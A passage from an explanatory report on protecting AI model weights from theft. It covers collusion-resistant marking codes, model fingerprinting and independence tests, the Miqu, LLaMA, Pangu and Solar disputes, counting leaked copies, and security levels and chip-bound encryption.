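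2. Each recipient gets a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a leaked copy turns up, the owner looks at every position where it has a 1. Recipients who also have a 1 there gain √((1 − p)/p) points, and those with a 0 lose √(p/(1 − p)) points.
4. The owner accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If p is 0.1, a recipient with a 1 gains 3 points and a recipient with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. This holds whatever the colluders do, because they choose the leaked copy's bits without knowing the innocent recipient's code. The colluders' totals rise, since they can put a 1 in the leaked copy only where at least one of them had a 1.

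Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, give the length of Tardos's original code as

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up

where ε is the greatest acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent person. Take 1,000 customers, up to 10 colluders and ε of one in a million. The logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 100 × 14 = 140,000 bits. The chance of accusing any innocent customer at all is then at most 0.1 per cent. The threshold is 2,800 points, while an innocent customer's total would typically be within about 370 points of zero. Withstanding 20 colluders would take four times as many bits.

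Škorić and colleagues proved that the constant can drop from 100 to about 40 for large groups, and to about 20 if the totals follow a bell curve. At 20, the same case needs about 27,000 bits.

People first wanted these codes for films, but they are much easier to fit into weights. According to Škorić and colleagues, a typical system can reliably recover about seven bits per minute of video, so 140,000 bits would take about two weeks of video. The example model has a trillion weights, or about 7 million for each bit.

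But holders of weights have more options than the proof covers. They can average their copies instead of choosing a 0 or a 1, or change weights where their copies agree. Guo and colleagues tested averaging with up to eight users. With one setting on Llama 3, they could still detect all eight, but the number of users they detected varied with the settings.

Liu and colleagues also tested averaging. The table gives the largest group they tried in which they correctly identified every member in every trial:

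| Positions in the code | Symbols to choose from | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 64 | 50 | 20 |

The paper also claims that at least one colluder can be identified in groups of up to 100. That result comes from tests with 100 customers, so in a group of 100 everyone was a colluder and no accusation could be wrong. The figures for 10,000 customers are more informative, and a group of five would still be large for most leaks.

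Their codes are thousands of times shorter than Tardos's because averaging preserves the proportion of colluders who have each symbol. If three of five colluders have the same symbol in some position, the adapter for that symbol appears at three-fifths of its normal strength. The owner can work out which group of customers would produce those proportions. The tests cover only averaging, whereas Tardos's proof holds for any choice of bits the colluders make.

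### The miqu leak

In January 2024 a language model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the web forum 4chan. In users' first tests, it matched or beat the best open model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model belonged to the company. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and described the leaked version as "quantised (and watermarked)". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it was an old model Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

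Mensch did not say that the watermark identified the leaker. He named no customer and did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak. "Watermarked" could mean that each customer's copy had its own identifier, or that every copy had the same mark of ownership. Mistral could also have learned the source from its records or from the customer. Mensch said that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", so there may have been many possible sources.

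The leak also does not show that the mark survived quantisation. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had given partners a quantised version. If that is right, Mistral may have added the mark after quantising the model, so the leak would not test whether the mark survives quantisation.

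### Keeping records of marked copies

Every marked copy has different bytes, so it needs its own recorded hash and signature. If the marks affected the whole model, the piece hashes for the 2 TB example model would grow from 1 GB for one copy to 1 TB for 1,000 copies, half the size of the model itself. Marking a single layer avoids most of this, because the hashes of all the other layers stay the same. Marking also complicates trusted reruns, because the trusted machine has to use the same marked version as the server it is checking. Even a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

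The owner doesn't have to store 1,000 full copies, because software can recreate each one from the original, the key and the list of identifiers. However, a thief who takes the unmarked original gets a model with no mark to trace. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner ever has the original. In practice, the owner would have to keep it off the servers that answer customers and run only marked copies there.

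The owner's ability to recreate any copy also weakens its case in a dispute. A customer accused of a leak can reply that the owner, or one of its staff, could have made the same file. The owner could use a dated log of hashes to show that it had assigned that copy to the customer before the leak, but not to show who released it. Another dispute arises if a thief adds a second mark and claims to own the model. Guo and colleagues argue that the real owner can settle this by producing the unmarked original and a version with only the owner's mark.

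Even an undisputed mark shows only which customer's copy leaked. An intruder may have stolen it from the customer, who may not know about the theft. Every later duplicate carries the same mark, so if customer 17's copy passes through 300 more people, the last copy can still be traced only to customer 17.

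## Working out which model a suspect copy descends from

Medieval scribes usually copied the mistakes in the manuscripts they worked from, so scholars can draw family trees from shared errors. In *The Phylogeny of The Canterbury Tales* (1998), Barbrook, Howe and colleagues applied software from evolutionary biology to 58 fifteenth-century manuscripts of Chaucer's "The Wife of Bath's Prologue". Only changes to the text help with such a tree, because two manuscripts that share Chaucer's original words could have inherited them by any route.

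Bit-identical copies of a model have no differences that would show which was copied from which. But people often alter a model once they have it, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new text), pruning it (removing the weights that seem to matter least) or merging it with another model. Later copies inherit each change, as copies of a manuscript inherit a scribe's error.

Suppose one team fine-tunes model O and moves its weights a distance of 3, in some unit, to make model A. Another team moves O's weights a distance of 4 to make B, and someone later moves A's weights a distance of 2 to make C. In a space with billions of dimensions, unrelated changes are almost at right angles to one another, so the distances follow Pythagoras's theorem:

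| | O | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | | |
| B | 4 | 5 | |
| C | 3.6 | 2 | 5.4 |

An investigator who has only the four files can recover the tree by joining the closest models (C to A, A to O, O to B), but the distances don't show which model came first.

A weight fingerprint is a property that a model has without anyone adding it and that its descendants tend to keep. Unlike a deliberate mark, it can't distinguish one customer's copy from another's, but it works even if the owner did nothing before the theft.

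### Measures that rearrangement does not change

Simple distances stop working when someone reorders a model's neurons or removes some of them, because the weights no longer line up. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use quantities that stay the same when the order changes. Their method has four steps:

1. From each of the first eight layers, take the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, which together determine how strongly each token draws on the others.
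2. Calculate the products QKᵀ and QᵀK, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns.
3. Take the 256 largest singular values of the first product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second, and scale each list to a standard length.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the suspect's 4,096 numbers and the original's. A total below 24 counts as a match.

A matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping its rows turns the ellipse on its side but doesn't change the lengths of the axes, so the singular values stay the same. When the team reordered a small model throughout, its fingerprint changed by only 0.005.

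Ordinary changes moved a copy further from the original. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B was 0.02 from the original, the chat version was 0.8 away, and CodeLlama-7B, which Meta had trained on another 500 billion tokens, was 12.7 away. The closest unrelated model was at 34.5. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, the method was right 99.6 per cent of the time. That figure is slightly inflated, because the team chose the threshold of 24 for its accuracy on the same benchmark. The method failed mainly on a model whose maker had merged in only a small share of another model's weights.

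### Comparing internal activity

An investigator can also give two models the same text and compare what happens inside them. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on how models react to a contradiction:

1. Write 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record its attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Subtract one prompt's maps from the other's.
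3. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference. Together they give a long list of numbers for each pair of prompts.
4. Calculate how similar each list is to every other, which gives a table of 60 rows and 60 columns. Do the same for the second model.
5. Compare the two tables.

If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the entries in the two tables, after subtracting the row and column averages, the final score is

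CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 when the two tables have the same pattern. The models can have different numbers of layers, because both tables are still 60 by 60. For a model with 7 billion weights, the whole procedure takes about five minutes on one GPU.

AttnDiff's main result is a similarity above 0.98 for relatives and below 0.22 for unrelated families, but a wider test on 36 relatives and 33 unrelated models showed that this gap does not hold for all models. With the threshold at 0.25, the method found every relative, but its reported precision of 82 per cent means that it also flagged 8 of the unrelated models. At 0.90 it flagged no unrelated models, but the reported scores imply that it missed 8 of the relatives.

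Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging. They record a model's internal signals while it reads ten texts, and software sorts the neurons into 64 groups that tend to be active together. For group i in one model and group j in the other, they calculate how closely the two rise and fall together over each text, and average the N results:

ρᵢⱼ = (ρᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ + ρᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ + … + ρᵢⱼ⁽ᴺ⁾) / N

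The fingerprint score is the largest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages. It was 0.949 for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 0.958 for the equivalent Qwen2.5 pair. But the largest of 4,096 correlations can be fairly high by chance, so the score means little until someone compares it with the highest score for models known to be unrelated.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons why unrelated models can look alike inside. The first is a flaw in how similarity is calculated. When they calculated CKA for two sets of random numbers, with 200 inputs and 8,192 numbers per input, the score was 0.976. The expected score for n inputs and d random numbers per input is about d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A standard correction reduced the score to 0.001.

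The second reason is that training seems to make models more alike. Even after the correction, seven models with no common ancestor scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. REEF, an earlier fingerprinting method that compares models' internal states directly, treats only scores below 0.5 as unrelated, so it would have wrongly linked all seven. In another REEF test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored closer to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

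Tang and colleagues propose a fingerprint called TrFP, which records how much each layer of a model changes the internal state, how that change compares with the next layer's, and how far the state has moved from where it began. In a plot of 56 models from seven families, derived models mostly followed paths close to those of their sources.

Another activity fingerprint uses a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, average a layer's internal state over many harmful prompts to get m₁ and over many harmless ones to get m₂. The layer's refusal direction is

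r = (m₁ − m₂) / |m₁ − m₂|

The method averages r over the middle layers and compares models by the angle between the results. In the main test, it assigned all 76 derivatives to the correct family out of six. Every derivative came from one of those six families, so the test could not show how often the method would wrongly link an unrelated model to one of them. In a separate test, eight independently trained models all scored below 0.1 against one another.

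### Pruned and distilled models

The 76 derivatives included quantised, fine-tuned and merged models and some with adapters, but no pruned or distilled ones. Xu and Sheng tested one pruned model and one distilled model separately. The pruned model scored only about 0.3 against other descendants of the same Llama model, and the distilled one scored mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. Both are above their suggested rejection threshold of 0.2, though the pruned model is close to it.

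Pruning affects the methods very differently:

| Method | Fine-tuned relatives | Pruned relatives | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF (distance, lower is closer) | 0.5 to 21.0 | 2.8 to 23.3 | 34.5 or more |
| AttnDiff (similarity) | 0.986 to 0.999 | 0.988 to 1.000 | 25 of 33 below 0.25 |
| Refusal direction (similarity) | 0.68 to 0.93 | about 0.3 | below 0.1 |

The pruned model's distance of 23.3 is just within SELF's threshold of 24. Its makers later retrained it, which brought the distance down to 16.8. PCS, an older method that compares weights directly, gave a similarity of zero for the same model because the model's matrices had changed size.

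If someone distils a stolen or rival model into one that starts from fresh random weights, a fingerprint of inherited weights can't detect it. Zhang, Xu and Zheng report that SELF recognises distilled models, and give distances of 3.4 to 4.8 for three from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek made those three by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own model R1. SELF matched them to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights they inherited, and they contained no weights from R1.

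Activity fingerprints may show a similarity between two models when one was trained on the other's output, as well as when it was built from the other's weights. AttnDiff gave similarities of about 0.79 between FuseLLM-7B and two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. FuseLLM-7B's makers had used those models' output in training but had not copied their weights. An owner could not tell from such a score whether someone had taken the weights or only trained on the output.

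### Testing whether two models are independent

A threshold such as 24 or 0.25 depends on which models a research team happened to try. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, instead calculate how often two models that began from separate random weights would look as similar as the suspect pair does. They rely on the fact that the order of a model's neurons is arbitrary:

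1. Measure how similar the two models are, comparing neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2 and so on.
2. Shuffle the first model's neurons, which does not change its behaviour, and measure again. Repeat this T times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that were at least as similar) / (T + 1).

If the suspect is independent of the first model, that model's real neuron order is another random order and should fit no better than the shuffled ones. If the suspect was fine-tuned from that model, its 500th neuron still resembles the original's 500th neuron, so only the real order fits. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100.

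A faster version can give far smaller values. Software pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar available neuron in the other, and then checks whether the pairs have the same positions. With h neurons, and a difference in position of dᵢ for pair i, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_h²) / (h(h² − 1))

If two models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so r has a known distribution and is usually close to 0. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, then combines the p-values across layers.

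Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the limit of what the computer could represent. This held even for Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2's. The p-values for Llama 2 and four independently trained models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. Comparing the models' predictions worked much worse. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some independent models' predictions did.

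The test also confirmed the parentage of Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral. Against Llama 2 70B, p was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

The p-values are valid whatever the suspect's maker did, because the proof makes assumptions only about how the owner trained the first model. But a large p-value does not show that the suspect is independent. If someone has reordered a copy's neurons, their positions no longer match the original's and the test misses the copying. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version for models whose neurons each have two sets of incoming weights, as in most recent language models. It pairs neurons between the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering a copy's neurons changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree.

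This second version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results across 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It also works when models differ in size or design, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama-3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. As a control, the team trained two models of the same design on the same text, changing only the starting weights and data order. The second version's results at four stages of training ranged from 0.027 to 0.81, so similar training did not produce a false match.

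### Which model came first

A tiny p-value shows that two models are related, but either could be the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024)) infers the direction from how many extreme values the weights contain, using a quantity called kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ)/σ)⁴

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight and σ is the standard deviation. The fourth power makes extreme weights dominate the average. Developers commonly draw a model's starting weights from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Broad early training tends to add extreme values, and later specialised training may remove some. The method joins the models with the most similar weights, as in the example with O, A, B and C, and treats the model with the highest kurtosis as the root.

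The rule fails when the later training is also broad, since the child may then have more extreme weights than its parent. An investigator often doesn't know what kind of training a suspect has had, so dated records are better evidence of which model is the parent. An owner who kept intermediate versions from the training run can show how the model developed from random weights, which someone who copied only the finished file cannot easily do.

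Public model libraries record the parentage of some models. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model theirs came from and say whether they fine-tuned, quantised or merged it, or added an adapter, and it displays these relationships as a tree. A thief is unlikely to fill this in truthfully, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a model has no parent. Investigators can still use the records to find known relatives for testing a fingerprint, and to find innocent explanations for a match, such as two companies having built on the same public model.

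A sound test is most likely to mislead an owner when two models share an ancestor. If Mistral had used an independence test to search for copies of Miqu, every descendant of Llama 2 70B would have matched, including many that had nothing to do with Mistral. As with manuscripts, the useful evidence is the changes from the ancestor that both models share. To find them, the owner should subtract the public model's weights from both models and compare what is left.

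Let u be the owner's changes to the public model and v the changes someone made after stealing the result. If u and v are unrelated, the similarity between u and the suspect's total changes, u + v, is about

|u| / √(|u|² + |v|²)

The score is 0.71 if the later changes are as large as the owner's. If another company had fine-tuned the public model separately, its model would score near zero, unless the company had used similar text that pushed the weights in a similar direction.

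### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Four days later, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that the paper gave a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention weights, and that its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder noted that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

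The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the paper behind the allegation, compares how widely the weights are spread in each layer, which reduces a large matrix to one number, and does not match individual weights. Short lists of numbers that both tend to rise from layer to layer will correlate strongly whatever their origin. For example, the correlation between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 is 0.99. To judge the result, a reader needs to know how often unrelated models with the same number of layers reach 0.927.

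For another set of weights, the paper's main comparison is a single pair of models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, which differ substantially although both come from Alibaba. One pair can't show how much unrelated models usually vary. The paper also argues that its fingerprint must be very durable because it survived Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training. But the fingerprint survived that training only if Pangu began as Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

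The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that named "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" as the copyright holder. Huawei said it had used other open-source code according to the rules, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. The line is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied Qwen's weights, because a company can run its own weights with someone else's code.

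Both models' weights are public, so anyone can apply a test that compares individual neurons. A match would be hard for Huawei to explain. Failing to find one would be less conclusive, because training on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times the longest fine-tuning that Zhu and colleagues tested, might remove the traces.

### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The second dispute began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Seokhyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered its model in a government project that required teams to train from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that Ko had found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in parts of the two models. The next day Upstage held a public session,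 streamed it on YouTube and disclosed its full training record. Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing his claim before checking further.

Ko had compared LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals in each layer, using cosine similarity. This measures the angle between two lists of numbers, and the angle is small whenever both lists consist of similar positive values. Suppose two unrelated lists each have an average of μ and a standard deviation of s. Their cosine similarity is then about

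μ² / (μ² + s²)

If two unrelated lists of numbers each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 1/1.01, or 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first removes the effect of the shared average and gives the ordinary correlation.

Ko's company published this correction itself. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the figures for four pairs:

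| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi (Microsoft) and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An unrelated Microsoft model scored as more similar to GLM than Solar did on the original measure. Matching layers of Solar and GLM, the two disputed models, had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, but layers at different depths had 0.940, so almost any two layers would have looked like a copy.

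The correction removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove that the company had trained its model from scratch. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of a model this size, and Sionic AI concluded that they cannot show on their own whether one model descends from another. The training record addressed that question much more directly. This case also involved a dispute over code. Digital Today reported that Upstage had reused some open-source code to make its model easier to run, and had changed the licence wording to credit the source properly.

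### How strong the evidence should be

The accusers in both disputes were challenging claims of original work. Theft was not at issue, because Alibaba and Zhipu had already published the weights in question. An accusation of theft needs at least as much care, and a high similarity score is not enough unless the accuser also shows how unrelated models score on the same measure.

The published baselines are small. None of AttnDiff's 33 unrelated models scored above 0.90, but if the true false-alarm rate were 9 per cent, all 33 would still pass about one time in 22. How the accuser found the suspect also matters. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a search through 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 1,000 false matches. A match is much more convincing if access logs or a witness had already pointed to that model.

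Scores also vary with the input texts and the team running the test. Zhang, Xu and Zheng ran REEF on Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models. The highest similarity was 0.24 with one set of texts and 0.68 with another. Tang and colleagues used the first set of texts on other unrelated models and got an average of 0.72. Published scores for the older PCS method differ even more. *SELF* lists a similarity of 0.025 between Llama-2-7B and WizardMath-7B, while *ATTNDIFF* lists 0.997 for the same pair.

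A dishonest accuser could choose inputs that make unrelated models look related. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for such inputs and raised the similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 per cent on a fingerprint called HuRef-ICS, without changing either model. Someone other than the accuser should therefore choose the inputs, or the parties should use a method that needs no inputs, such as SELF.

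Independence tests come closest to proof, because p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ rule out coincidence for any practical purpose. The conclusion could still be wrong if somebody tested the wrong file, if the two models share a public ancestor, or if the owner's training broke one of the test's assumptions.

Outsiders could check the Solar claim within days because both models were public. The owner of a secret model cannot let outsiders run the same check without giving the weights away. Zhang, Xu and Zheng assume that a trusted third party will get temporary access to both models. An owner could prepare by giving that party a dated copy of SELF's 4,096 numbers before any dispute begins.

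## Counting copies and getting them back

An owner can use a fingerprint to tell that one suspect model is stolen, but not how many other copies exist. Perfect copying makes that number very hard to limit.

### A chain with no last copy

Suppose the first analog copy of a recording has a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB and nobody will use a copy below 40 dB. If each copy is made from the previous one, noise power grows in proportion to the number of copies, so the hundredth copy is the last usable one. Digital copies verified with hashes don't accumulate noise, so copying can continue indefinitely.

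If every holder made one new tape in each round, 100 rounds would still produce about 10³⁰ tapes, far more than anyone could manufacture. Noise therefore mattered mainly because it made any tapes the owner failed to destroy less valuable. If the owner destroyed the master and every tape up to and including the ninetieth generation, the remaining tapes would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 40.4 dB or worse and could be copied for at most nine more generations.

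Weights don't lose value in this way. Even if an owner destroyed 999,999 of a million stolen copies, there would be a million again in 20 days if the number of copies doubled daily.

The owner therefore has to find every copy, which quickly becomes less likely as the number of copies grows. If the owner has a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, the chance of finding all of them is 90 per cent for 10 copies, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Holders may also keep making copies. If each makes one a week and the owner then destroys 40 per cent of all copies, the total still grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each week. It shrinks only if the owner destroys more than half of the copies every week.

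### Why a search gives no maximum

Finding k copies proves that at least k existed. To estimate the total, an owner could use a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search the internet independently. One finds 40 copies, the other finds 50, and 20 copies are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all copies, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100.

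This estimate assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. A copy on a drive in somebody's desk can't appear on either list, so the teams would get the same results whether there were no such drives or 10,000. The method can estimate how many copies are on the public internet, but it can't set an upper bound on the total.

Serial numbers would make copies easier to count. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. But bit-identical files have no serial numbers, and an owner who marks each copy can number only the copies they hand out.

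### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 shows how little an owner can do once copies are public. On 24 February Meta offered the model to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence, approving requests case by case. A week later someone posted a download link for the entire package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The package contained four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, they would total about 236 GB and fit easily on a household drive.

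The link used BitTorrent, which has no central store. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, checks each piece against a list of hashes, and has downloaders send the pieces they have to others. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that the model was soon available through several torrents. Someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

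Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. If a website's operator complies with a request, the file is removed from that site, which makes the model harder for casual users to find and may discourage businesses from using it. But this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Torrent software can show roughly how many computers are sharing a file at a given moment, but not how many people downloaded it and disconnected, or copied it to another drive.

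Meta could count the researchers it had approved to use LLaMA, but after the model leaked, nobody could tell how many people had it. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had been "irreversibly leaked", citing news reports about LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu.

### A copying flag for digital audio

Lawmakers faced the same problem when digital audio tape (DAT) arrived in the 1980s. Record companies feared home users would make endless perfect copies, and their threats of lawsuits kept cheap DAT recorders off the American market. In 1987 the industry proposed that recorders be built not to record any music that lacked a certain band of high frequencies, which the companies would remove from their releases. Musicians and audio magazines objected to the damage this would do to the sound, and the proposal never got past a congressional committee.

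The eventual compromise left the music alone and put a flag beside it. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS). Digital audio equipment already sent short blocks of technical information along with the sound. An earlier proposal, printed in the Congressional Record (1990), describes blocks of 192 bits, most of which had no use yet. SCMS used two of them. One showed whether the recording was under copyright, and the other whether it was an original. The recorder read both and followed these rules:

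| What the recorder reads | Does it record? | What it writes on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted, original | Yes | Copyrighted, not original |
| Copyrighted, not original | No | Nothing |
| Not copyrighted | Yes | The same flags |

Under SCMS, someone could copy a CD to tape, but recorders would block copies of that tape. The system replaced a gradual loss of quality with a limit of one generation of copies.

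The system did not limit the number of copies, even when it worked perfectly. According to Stereophile, a recorder could make unlimited first-generation copies of an original. If 1,000 people owned the same CD and each made ten tapes from it, the system would allow all 10,000 tapes.

SCMS also worked only if the recorder enforced it. Noise is part of the recorded signal, so every analog recorder copied it, whatever its maker intended. The flag was separate from the music, so a device could ignore or change it and still make a perfect copy. A European electronics magazine published plans for such a device in the 1990s. Professional recorders often had SCMS switched off, and the law did not require it in personal computers, which soon became the usual way to copy music. A federal appeals court then ruled that a portable MP3 player was not a digital recorder under the Act, so its maker didn't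 have to include SCMS. The MP3 format has room for the flags, but no known player acts on them.

The Act also made manufacturers of digital recorders and blank digital media pay royalties, which gave copyright holders some compensation for home copies that nobody could count. Blank analog cassettes were exempt. Money is a poor remedy for model theft, however, if the danger is that a hostile government or criminal group has the model. A "do not copy" flag in a weights file would have the same weakness as SCMS, since ordinary computers would ignore it.

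### Keeping count before a theft

An owner has far more control over the number of copies before one leaks. A large AI company may have several master files, a few backups, and one working copy for each group of servers. If the example model has 3 master files, 2 backups and 20 server groups, the owner has 25 copies to protect, plus any that staff made and forgot.

Each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. If every copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5 per cent with 5 copies and 39 per cent with 50. RAND points out that one badly protected copy can matter more than all the rest, because a thief needs only one.

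RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to how capable an attacker the owner could stop. The rules about copies get stricter at each level:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rules about copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; prevent stray copies or search for them regularly |
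| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep a small number of central copies; several people, including a senior executive, approve each new one |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Keep every copy in a physically separate, protected installation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep every copy on a completely isolated network or in special hardware that cannot output it |

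At SL2, researchers can still sometimes copy weights to another server for convenience, so a company may not know how many copies it has. At SL3, staff can no longer do this. No more than 20 people can make copies, and the system records each copy, so the owner can state how many authorised copies exist. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

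A later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would restrict where copies can be by keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave must be in a single building, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights. To send a full set of weights to a second site, staff would have to carry it there on an encrypted drive. The drive would hold another copy, so the owner would have to add it to the inventory and erase it after delivery. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

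No company is close to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that best current practice falls short of it. The task force, which wrote the draft standard, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reaching it would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies, which would mean 2031 or later.

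An inventory limits only the copies its owner controls, and it would still list 25 after a theft.

### Encrypting weights for approved chips

Owners can make stolen files useless by encrypting them so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The number of copies then matters much less. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design of this kind for chips in small devices:

1. The manufacturer permanently stores a private key in each chip. A matching public key, which anyone may see, comes with a certificate for that chip.
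2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key.
3. The developer encrypts that key with one chip's public key and adds the hash of the program allowed to use the model.
4. A protected part of the chip recovers the key and checks the program. If the program is the right one, the chip decrypts the weights as it loads them, without showing them to the main processor.

Anyone can duplicate the encrypted file, but each accelerator chip needs its own package containing the key. The example model runs on groups of about 32 chips, so 20 groups need about 640 packages. If the developer issues only 640, at most 640 chips can use the file, however many copies exist, which is a limit that searching for stolen files can't establish.

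Data centres can get similar protection from confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a protected area of a chip. The chip can also send a signed report of the software it is running, which the owner can check before releasing the decryption key. Gekker and colleagues gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. In 2024, RAND found overwhelming agreement on its value but considered it not yet ready for routine use on AI chips.

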